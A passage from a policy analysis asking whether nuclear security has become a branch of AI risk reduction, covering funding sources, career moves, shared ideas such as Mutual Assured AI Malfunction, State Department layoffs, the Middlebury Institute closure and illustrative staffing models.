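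This would be good evidence that nuclear security has become a branch of AI risk reduction if AI risk groups had paid for all of them. The commentary's list of funders includes the Future of Life Institute and the AI company Anthropic, but also the Pentagon, the US nuclear weapons agency, the MacArthur Foundation and Carnegie Corporation. The list doesn't include how much each gave. AI risk organizations clearly helped set the questions at FAS, but there is little sign that they set them for the field as a whole.

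### Where do people build careers?

Nuclear experts' limited knowledge of AI suggests that nuclear security has not become a branch of AI risk reduction. Julia Berghofer of the European Leadership Network told Carnegie Corporation of New York in October 2025 that few nuclear experts have a strong technical or machine-learning background, and that the reverse is also true. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's AI course keep their jobs, so the course adds a skill to a nuclear career.

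Some people have moved between the fields, in both directions. According to ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russian nuclear arms control before he turned to computer chips. Matthew Gentzel went from policy research with OpenAI to managing Longview's nuclear fund. Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy in Biden's White House, often discusses AI but now works at Sandia, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AI companies also want to take part in nuclear debates, and OpenAI had a speaker on the nuclear panel at the Vatican meeting. These examples are too few to show how common such moves are or which direction is more common.

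Career advice is more likely to draw people away from the nuclear field than to change what they do in it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers with a large social benefit, ranks the risks of advanced AI first in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. It estimates that only around 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems under control and in line with human intentions. A graduate who accepts that ranking can go straight into AI without studying missiles first. The two fields therefore compete for some of the same people, but neither is the usual way into the other.

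### Who borrows ideas from whom?

The FAS project, whose final report is titled *Converging Risks*, shares its central idea with its funder, the Future of Life Institute. The institute uses "AI convergence" to mean AI's ability to amplify the dangers of nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber technologies, and argues that policymakers can no longer study each technology in isolation.

In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, a staff member who had started out in nuclear nonproliferation wrote that the words "existential risks" used to make them think first of nuclear weapons. After 18 months on the project, they thought much more about how AI acts as a "force multiplier" across several dangers. Such a change would be likely if nuclear security were becoming a branch of AI risk reduction, but this is one person's account of a project they worked on.

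Most of the ideas shared between the two fields have passed from nuclear security to AI risk reduction. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes that experts and officials regularly compare the invention of the atomic bomb with the possible arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking. Some have based policy proposals on the comparison. One proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed. Under this proposal, a country that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

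*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes that proposal and looks for other lessons in nuclear history. Fujimoto and Benz work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but were not writing on its behalf. They chose nuclear arms control as their model partly because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers reaching agreements that each side could verify.

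Fujimoto and Benz think the arms control approach fails for AI at verification. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Nobody can yet take a comparable measurement of an AI model. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside these models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the researchers' methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

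They suggest that countries might start with confidence-building measures, which reduce suspicion through openness and cooperation without limiting anyone's weapons. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) roundtable on nuclear risk led to similar advice. Its participants doubted that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work, and several objected to Washington's habit of treating the Manhattan Project as the model for AI, since companies now lead the research. FAS therefore recommended small steps toward shared norms rather than an attempt to copy the whole system of nuclear treaties.

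Nuclear history can also serve as an argument against AI agreements. In 2026, the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* published "Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake" by Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg. On the side of arms control, the Arms Control Association ran "Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age" as a feature in the July 2026 issue of its magazine. People on both sides think the nuclear record is relevant evidence, so nuclear specialists have a role in AI policy without leaving their own subject.

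#### Nuclear knowledge inside AI companies

AI companies also need facts that only nuclear institutions have. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a tool with government laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. The tool sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones (Salem, 2025, *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*). Anthropic said the information is so sensitive that a private company would struggle to judge the risk alone.

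In early tests the tool sorted 96 percent of conversations correctly. Even at that accuracy it could raise many false alarms, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear science has an innocent reason. If one conversation in 1,000 were worrying and the tool misjudged 4 percent of each kind, it would flag about 40 harmless conversations for every worrying one. These mistakes would affect students and nuclear engineers, so the tool still needs people who know which information is dangerous.

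This work is both nuclear nonproliferation, since it aims to stop the spread of weapons knowledge, and AI safety, since it limits what a model will tell people. But the AI company depends on the nuclear agency for expertise, which is the opposite of what one would expect if nuclear security had become a branch of AI risk reduction.

Judging how much power AI could give a country also requires nuclear knowledge. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment argue that the most important thing AI could do to global security is undermine nuclear deterrence. As Rodriguez summarizes their case, a country with a huge lead in AI still could not impose its will on a rival that could strike back with nuclear weapons. The stakes of the AI race therefore depend partly on whether AI can find submarines, disable command networks or improve missile defences. The 80,000 Hours Podcast's *how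 AGI won't end mutually assured destruction (probably)* (2026) calls this perhaps the most important question in geopolitics. Even people who put AI first may need specialists on sonar and missile defence to answer it.

### Is nuclear war still a danger in itself?

#### Kimball: the two dangers belong together

In September 2026, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's magazine that AI and nuclear war "can no longer be understood or governed in isolation". He took the phrase from the mission statement of the Vatican meeting, where he had quoted it with approval in his speech.

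Kimball's best reasons concern how militaries connect their systems. In the speech, published by the Arms Control Association, he says the Pentagon plans to integrate the command systems of its nuclear and conventional forces. A cyberattack on conventional forces could then look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal, and badly configured software for conventional weapons could cause someone to use a nuclear weapon by accident. His September article adds that autonomous weapons might strike sites linked to a country's nuclear forces and provoke a nuclear response. He says India carried out an attack of this kind in its 2025 war with Pakistan.

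If Kimball is right, rules that apply only to nuclear systems will miss some of the ways AI could lead to nuclear war. But his examples are all military, so they support governing military AI and nuclear weapons together and have little to do with, for example, how a company tests a chatbot. His article also mentions AI that improves itself, but only as something that would worsen the existing dangers.

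Much of what Kimball wants would make just as much sense if AI did not exist. He proposes that the five recognized nuclear powers freeze the number of strategic launchers they have, which fire or carry long-range nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has about 550 if empty silos count, and Britain and France have about 96 combined. Each country could verify the others' compliance with its own satellites and other intelligence.

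Kimball thinks a freeze would reduce tension and so make it easier to hold talks on AI in nuclear operations. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests the opposite order, with cooperation on AI making cooperation on nuclear risk easier. Its survey of current nuclear dangers mostly covers subjects other than AI, such as China's missile test in the Pacific in July 2026 and North Korea's continuing work on missiles. Kimball and Perry World House both regard nuclear war as the thing to prevent.

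#### FAS: AI runs through every risk

For about seventy years, governments mostly dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological dangers through separate treaties and institutions. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that AI is breaking down these divisions. AI can help attackers and introduce new weaknesses into the systems they attack. A capability developed for one purpose may be dangerous in another field. Events could also unfold faster, leaving people less time to check the facts and coordinate a response.

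AI can affect every risk without being the best place to reduce each of them. The report's formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence, illustrates this. Suppose AI raised both the nuclear threat and the world's vulnerability to it by 20 percent. Nuclear risk would rise by 44 percent, but governments could more than cancel the increase by reducing the consequences of a war by a third, perhaps by cutting their arsenals. These numbers are invented, and FAS warns that the formula is only a rough guide because the three factors influence one another.

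The examples FAS gives support the older methods. Cold War hotlines made misunderstandings less likely, and treaties such as New START were meant to limit the damage a war could do. The report therefore makes a good case for asking how AI changes nuclear danger, but a weaker one for treating nuclear danger as part of the AI problem.

#### The case from ranking causes

A reader's comment on the 80,000 Hours article *Nuclear weapons problem profile* is the clearest statement that nuclear work matters most where it touches AI. The commenter was struck by how little the article said about AI and guessed that most of the danger of nuclear war in the next three decades might be linked to it, but called this a weak guess without much basis for numbers. People who expect AI to soon transform the world have another reason to think this way. They worry less about a nuclear war in 2060 because by then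 AI may have changed the conditions that today's nuclear policies are meant for.

The strength of this case depends on what counts as a disaster. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential) at about 0.01 percent. Someone who cares only about that outcome has little reason to work on nuclear war except where it affects AI. But 80,000 Hours also puts the chance of a nuclear war in that time at 20 to 50 percent, and thinks a large one could very plausibly kill billions of people. For anyone who cares about those deaths, nuclear war is worth preventing regardless of its effect on AI, and 80,000 Hours still lists it as a separate problem.

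Two other comments on the *Nuclear weapons problem profile* argue in the opposite direction. One points out that many of the ways AI could lead to extinction pass through nuclear war, pandemics or the collapse of food production, so work on those dangers is insurance in case efforts to control AI fail. The other objects to comparing "AI risk" with "nuclear risk" at all, since a broader label always covers more danger. By that logic, computers are more dangerous than AI and subatomic particles more dangerous still, yet nobody concludes that donors should fund particle safety. The commenter would rather compare specific projects by how much good they do for their cost.

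That objection also applies to the claim that nuclear security has become a branch of AI risk reduction. Someone can describe almost any nuclear problem as an AI problem by finding a place where software affects it, but that does not show that AI experts are the right people to solve it.

#### Mian and Glaser: where is the evidence?

Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser of Princeton found little evidence that new technology had altered any country's nuclear strategy in the past decade. They told Carnegie Corporation of New York that the world is "still at the stage of claims and budgets". In their view, people justify the spending by pointing to a future in which the technologies finally matter, and their motives include corporate and military interests and governments' wish to match or dominate their rivals.

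Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin take nearly the opposite position in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, their 2026 introduction to a set of articles in the *Texas National Security Review*. They argue that new technologies affect the balance between nuclear rivals so much that the assumptions of rationality and deterrence "no longer hold". One of their main reasons is that other weapons "may be able" to do what once required a nuclear bomb, which is a claim about the future. Another is that new technologies affect how leaders think in a crisis, which could be true without any change in official strategy.

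Some evidence from China fits Mian and Glaser's view. The commentary in AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which was for AI to make nuclear decisions. But a military would probably not advertise its most secret nuclear projects, so their absence from the requests is only modest evidence.

Mian and Glaser disagree with Kimball less than it first appears. They write about strategy, such as what forces a country builds and when it would use them, while Kimball worries about the software officers use to understand a crisis. A military can adopt that software without changing its strategy. Mian and Glaser contradict FAS more directly. Its report mostly sets aside the view that AI is overhyped, because the global risks are easier to see from the other perspectives. Mian and Glaser might reply that this reasoning assumes what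 is in dispute.

The cause-ranking argument is harder to rebut because it is about the next 30 years. The lack of change in the past ten years is some reason to doubt that AI will soon account for most nuclear danger, but AI has improved so quickly that the past may be a poor guide.

None of these disagreements is about whether nuclear war matters without AI. Even the cause-ranking comment is about how much of the danger is linked to AI, and it does not dismiss the rest. People outside the arms control groups are also making nuclear policy arguments that AI specialists could not answer. In May 2026, in an article reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy, five veterans of earlier US nuclear reviews urged the United States to load more warheads onto its existing missiles, arguing that it now has to deter Russia and China at the same time. A group that wants to oppose this needs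 to know about Russian and Chinese forces. The most important of the five tests is purpose, and by that test the field is clearly not a branch of AI risk reduction.

### Branch or overlap?

This evidence suggests that nuclear security overlaps with AI risk reduction rather than being a branch of it. Both fields cover AI in nuclear command and ways to stop AI models from giving out weapons knowledge, and arms control history is useful to both. Outside these shared topics, the nuclear field still works on explosive testing and the size of arsenals, while AI safety researchers study how to keep autonomous systems under control.

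The word can mislead because it suggests two fields of similar size. According to AI Frontiers, research on the existential risks of AI has received several billion dollars, while private grants for nuclear work were about $47 million a year before MacArthur left. A small field that shares part of its subject with a much richer one could come to depend on it, even if nobody intended that. At FAS, one grant from an AI organization paid for the work and came with a partner that helped shape the questions.

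But the AI project ended with its grant, and the FAS team that counts nuclear warheads carried on without it.

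## Is expertise on other nuclear dangers being lost?

Some expertise is being lost, but the clearest losses are in the US government and had nothing to do with AI. The State Department laid off nuclear diplomats in 2025. Separately, a well-known graduate school stopped admitting nonproliferation students because it was losing money. AI may be taking time from other nuclear work at NGOs and think tanks, but nobody publishes the staffing figures that would show how much.

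### Seven dangers that need no AI to explain them

New START, which expired on February 5, had limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range weapons each (Drozdenko 2026, *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*). In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits. His offer left out the inspections and data exchanges through which officials on each side learned about the other's forces (Messmer 2026, *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race*).

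The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document. Explosive nuclear testing may also resume. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, November 2025* (2025) collects press reports that Donald Trump had announced the United States would restart nuclear testing on an "equal basis" with other nations, and that China was rapidly expanding its test site.

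Other dangers are regional. Perry World House writes that the United States and Israel have so far failed to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities or force Iran to negotiate away its programme. A satellite photographed a new building at North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site in April 2026. Analysts interviewed for The Cipher Brief's *That Other Nuclear Nightmare* fear that Russia is giving North Korea technical help in return for weapons and soldiers. India and Pakistan fought for several days in May 2025, and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan.

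China had about 600 warheads in 2025, up from about 300 in 2020 but far below the American total of around 3,700. Messmer worries about China's missile silos as well as its number of warheads. Silos are visible and cannot move, so in a crisis Chinese leaders might feel pressure to fire the missiles before an enemy destroyed them, despite China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

AI could make some of these dangers worse, but it caused none of them. They also call for different skills, so an expert on one can't easily take over another:

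| Danger | Skills | Some of those outside government who cover it |
|---|---|---|
| End of New START | Inspection, treaty drafting, knowledge of Russian forces | Arms Control Association, Union of Concerned Scientists, Chatham House |
| Failed review conference | Diplomacy among many governments, treaty law | Open Nuclear Network, Arms Control Association |
| Explosive testing | Seismology, weapons physics, satellite imagery | NTI, Arms Control Association |
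| Iran | Uranium enrichment, inspections, Iranian politics | James Martin Center, Arms Control Association |
| North Korea | Satellite imagery, modelling of bomb material, Korean | Stimson Center, James Martin Center, Open Nuclear Network |
| India and Pakistan | Regional politics, languages, history of past crises | Stimson Center, NTI |
| China's build-up | Chinese sources, satellite imagery, missile analysis | Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Chatham House |

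The table shows that nobody has abandoned any of the seven. It doesn't show the size of each team, and some are tiny. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025), a newsletter that covered New START, State Department layoffs and US bombs in Britain, lists five contributors, of whom only one is a senior analyst and one is an intern.

Coverage can also depend on a single project. From 2019, three research centres studied North Korea's weapons programme with Canadian government funding. Two of them modelled how the country turns mined uranium into bomb material, and Open Nuclear Network then worked out what kinds of nuclear force that material would allow. The project ended in March 2026, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Completes Multi-year VERTIC-led Project on Open-Source Assessments*. The experts still have their knowledge, but they will need other funding to continue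 the work. Some is available, as Carnegie Corporation approved two grants on North Korea in March 2026.

### The losses in government

In July 2025, nine months before the review conference opened, the State Department laid off about 1,350 people working on many subjects. They included its entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team, according to the Arms Control Association. Former officials wrote in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025) that the department had also closed the office that led its work on nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea. New Hampshire Public Radio's *State Dept. cuts China experts as administration says countering Beijing top priority* (2025) reported that it cut China specialists too.

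A civil servant who retired in March 2025 after 30 years in nonproliferation wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that each group of officials had taught the next. The writer thought the next generation was "in tatters" after the layoffs. According to a laid-off scientist writing in a later issue of The Foreign Service Journal (2025), the department eliminated almost all the working-level federal jobs in an office that handled weapons of mass destruction. The office remains on the organization chart because a law requires it to exist.

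These accounts come from people who lost their jobs or whose former colleagues did, so they are not neutral. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary now in charge of arms control, defended the changes to the Senate in March 2026, describing the department as "leaner and more efficient" and better suited to current problems (DiNanno, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) did not object to reorganizing the arms control offices but was concerned about the loss of skilled staff.

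In February 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US stockpile, lost some 300 employees in a round of firings, but it rehired almost all of them after an outcry, according to the Arms Control Association's *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (2025). The White House then asked Congress to cut the agency's nonproliferation budget by around $185 million and add $5.5 billion for weapons, as Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported. The proposed cut is about four times what private donors gave to all nuclear work in an average year before MacArthur left.

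Messmer argues that much of the knowledge needed for new negotiations survives among experts outside government. They are having trouble using it because visa restrictions and sanctions on think tanks and individuals make it hard for Americans and Russians to meet. Decades of practical experience could also disappear as officials retire. Messmer's evidence includes a survey sent to more than 30 arms control experts in Europe and North America, of whom only ten replied. Many of the ten stressed the need to preserve what inspectors had learned under New START.

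These losses are not evidence that AI is driving out other expertise, but they make that complaint more important. A think tank that reassigns a verification expert to AI work may be moving someone the government can no longer replace.

### A graduate school stops and restarts

The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, has long trained people for nuclear careers. Students in its master's program in nonproliferation and terrorism studies learn weapons science, arms control negotiation, open-source intelligence and a language. Nearly half of graduates use a second language at work, according to the Middlebury Institute's *Master of Arts in Nonproliferation and Terrorism Studies*. The last students to enter the program under Middlebury started in spring 2026.

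Middlebury College decided to eliminate graduate programs at its Monterey institute for financial reasons. The institute had 440 students, about half the 850 it had aimed for, and a faculty motion attributed more than $25 million a year of the college's losses to it, according to the Addison Independent's *College concluding some programs, courses at graduate school in Monterey* (2025). The college's president also cited falling enrolment and deficits in WAMC's *Middlebury College announces elimination of graduate programs at its Monterey California campus* (2025).

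The degree will continue under a new owner. Soka University of America (2026) announced in August that it was taking over the campus and expected classes to begin in fall 2027. The field should therefore lose roughly one year's intake to the interruption, provided students return and enough teachers stay. The James Martin Center, the research centre on the same campus, remains part of Middlebury and is still operating, according to the Middlebury Institute.

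### How AI could displace other nuclear work

Displacement happens when AI work uses money or expert time that would otherwise have gone to other nuclear work. Earmarked grants cause it most directly. An organization that loses $250,000 in core support and wins a $250,000 grant for AI work has the same budget, but it can no longer choose to spend that $250,000 on Iran.

Senior staff time is harder to replace than money. Funders like an experienced person to lead a project, and that person then has to supervise it, write for it and travel to its meetings. Xiaodon Liang is the only senior analyst on the Arms Control Association's newsletter. Liang also spoke for the association when Carnegie Corporation of New York interviewed its technology grantees, answering a question about AI failures in nuclear operations. Working on AI leaves Liang less time for New START, unless the grant also pays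 for someone to take over the older work. Other subjects take up senior staff time too. Patricia Jaworek, who directs NTI's nuclear policy programme, is also working on a study of nuclear explosions in space.

Replacing specialists with generalists would be the hardest change to notice. When an expert on North Korea retires, a think tank could hire someone who writes about emerging technology in several countries. It would have as many staff as before, and the new person might be excellent, but nobody there would read Korean. Learning a language and building contacts in a country take years, so the think tank could not quickly regain that expertise in a crisis.

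Training can have the same effect more slowly, because a young researcher who spends two years learning about AI has two fewer years for missiles or Chinese. But so far AI has not taken over the available training. *The Arms Control Knowledge Transfer Initiative* describes how the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, interviews former negotiators and searches archives so that others can learn from them. CSIS's *Future Arms Control Experts* describes a course that CSIS runs with the National Nuclear Security Administration for people with at least five years in the field. The first 20 participants worked in groups of four, each studying a different treaty. One of them wrote about the course in *Negotiating Stability*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, so even that think tank, which has a large AI programme, is interested in the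 older skills.

Other programmes teach particular skills or pay for research:

- The Federation of American Scientists planned a course for summer 2025 on how to study nuclear arsenals from open sources, with money from Carnegie Corporation.
- 38 North, the Stimson Center's publication on North Korea, invited young scholars to apply for fellowships in 2026–2027.
- The Stanton Foundation pays young scholars to do nuclear research for a year at places such as RAND and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the Stanton Foundation's *International and Nuclear Security*. The MIT Security Studies Program's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program* shows that it was still recruiting for 2026–2027.
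- Ploughshares' *Nuclear Futures Fellows* introduces eight fellows who started in August 2026. Their programme emphasizes long-term thinking and connections between issues, so it is closer to training for generalists.

The AI course at the Institute for Security and Technology has 26 participants, slightly more than the first CSIS group. But its participants keep their jobs, so the course does not take a graduate student away from studying Iran for a year the way a full-time AI fellowship might.

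### AI money can also keep experts in work

The Stimson Center shows how an organization can use interest in technology to support older expertise. The title of its fundraising statement, *Nuclear Disruption* (2025), would suit an AI project, but most of the text is about wars, alliances, the spread of weapons and the nuclear energy industry. It mentions AI by name only once, beside quantum technologies. The ten experts it lists include specialists on South Asia, Korea, Iran, China and Russia, so a donor attracted by the word "disruption" could end up funding regional expertise. The statement is evidence of this strategy, but it doesn't show how much money the Stimson Center has raised with it.

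The same AI grant can either displace work or save jobs. Suppose a think tank has ten nuclear analysts who cost $200,000 a year each, and it wins a two-year AI grant of $500,000. That provides $250,000 a year, enough for 1.25 posts.

If existing analysts do 80 percent of the AI work, they spend the equivalent of one full post less on other nuclear work. The think tank hires people to replace a quarter of that time, so other nuclear work loses 0.75 posts even though the organization has more money and slightly more staff. The grant covers $150,000 of salaries that core funds used to pay, and the loss occurs because the think tank spends the freed money on something else, such as rent or an old deficit. If it spent all of that money on nuclear analysts, other work would lose nothing.

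Now suppose the think tank had already lost core funding for 1.25 of its ten posts. Without the AI grant, it would have to cut those posts, leaving 8.75 for nuclear work unrelated to AI. With the grant, it can keep all ten, but 1.25 go to AI, so other nuclear work still gets 8.75.

| Situation | Total posts | AI | Other nuclear work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable budget, no AI grant | 10 | 0 | 10 |
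| Stable budget, AI grant | 10.5 | 1.25 | 9.25 |
| Core support lost, no AI grant | 8.75 | 0 | 8.75 |
| Core support lost, AI grant | 10 | 1.25 | 8.75 |

The loss of core support caused the loss of 1.25 posts, though an outsider who compared the first row with the last would blame AI. The AI grant kept experienced people on staff, and they could return to missiles or treaties if funding shifted again. That benefit shrinks with time, because someone who has not followed North Korea for five years is no longer really an expert on it.

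The same assumptions give a rough estimate of possible displacement across the field. NTI's FutureSafe, the FAS project and Carnegie Corporation's two AI grants come to about $2.3 million in a year when all are running. That would pay for 11.5 posts at $200,000 each, of which other nuclear work would lose about seven. By comparison, the $47 million a year that private donors gave before MacArthur left would pay for 235 posts. Seven is probably too high, since NTI and FAS hired new people to lead their projects and much of the work was not about nuclear weapons. But losing even seven posts could matter if they included those held by the few people who know how to inspect a missile base.

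### Do nuclear experts know too little about AI?

Some people in the field have the opposite worry, that nuclear experts know too little about AI. Carnegie Corporation paid for the AI course because it thought most nuclear experts outside government could not judge the technology's effects, and its grantee Julia Berghofer has said much the same. If they are right, the field needs to spend more time on AI, even if other subjects get less.

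Tom Weis and Alice Saltini, two more grantees, told Carnegie Corporation of New York that policymakers widely misunderstand the newest AI models. Unlike ordinary software, these models can do well on tests and still fail in use.

Arms control may also require more technical knowledge. Governments are unlikely to let inspectors examine their software, so Messmer suggests agreements about behaviour instead. Somebody who understands both treaties and software will have to work out how to verify compliance.

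This is a good reason to teach AI to people who work on early warning, command systems or verification, but a much weaker reason to teach it to an expert on Pakistani politics or a seismologist who monitors for nuclear tests. The field could easily be short of both people who understand AI and people who understand North Korea, because it has too little money for either.

### Is the effort going to the wrong AI problem?

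A guest author in AI Frontiers thinks research dwells too much on machines launching nuclear weapons, and argues that AI is more likely to lead humans into nuclear war in other ways.

One danger is an arms race. China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads, but few leaders would feel safe with 16 percent of a rival's AI capability. They see AI as a contest that one side could win permanently, so a rival's progress frightens them more than a few extra missiles would. AI capability is also hard to measure and therefore easy to exaggerate. In the 1950s Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and the author thinks those mistakes contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

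Leaders may also misjudge a crisis because of false information or too much faith in their own technology. American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online. Lastly, the author says AI-enabled guidance, which helps some gliding missiles manoeuvre around sensors, could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. That may be too pessimistic for an attack on the United States, because satellites would still detect the launch. But radar would confirm the attack later, so a president would have less time to decide with both kinds of evidence.

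The criticism is fair to studies that ask a chatbot whether it would start a nuclear war, but less fair to the main projects at nuclear organizations. The Arms Control Association's proposals cover targeting and early warning as well as launch, and Jack Shanahan worries most about how AI shapes what commanders believe. Perry World House says governments can fairly easily disavow the idea of letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, and it focuses on how militaries integrate AI. These projects are most open to the criticism on arms racing, since a rule about human control would do nothing to slow a race.

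The author's remedies would also need traditional expertise. They include limits on hypersonic missiles, better defences and more education about AI for political and military leaders. Limiting hypersonic missiles would require people who know how the missiles fly, what radars can detect and how inspectors counted launchers under earlier treaties. If donors accept this criticism, they should give some of their AI money to missile analysts.

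### What data would settle the matter?

In September 2025, a group of members of Congress asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio which nuclear and chemical weapons experts had left, from which offices, and how long each had served. They also asked which leadership posts were vacant and which remaining officials had experience negotiating with Russia or China, according to the Office of Congressman John Garamendi.

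Funders could ask the nuclear organizations for similar records. The most useful would be the hours staff spent on each subject every year, starting in 2020, before MacArthur announced it was leaving. Funders would also need to know who paid for those hours, which languages and technical skills each person had, and whom the organization hired when a specialist left. Job titles would not be enough, because a "senior policy analyst" might spend all week on AI or none of it.

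If AI were displacing other work, hours spent on subjects such as Iran and verification would fall after an organization received an AI grant, even though its other funding had not fallen, and they would fall further than at similar organizations without AI grants. If AI money were saving jobs, the organization would have lost core support before the grant arrived, and the analysts working on AI would be people it had been about to let go. Timesheets don't record what those analysts would otherwise have done, so funders would have to ask them.

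This comparison would need care, because organizations that win AI grants may already be larger or more interested in technology. But the field is small enough that funders could collect the records from nearly everyone. The consortium could start by asking who is working on each of the 12 projects it has already funded, and who is doing those people's old work.
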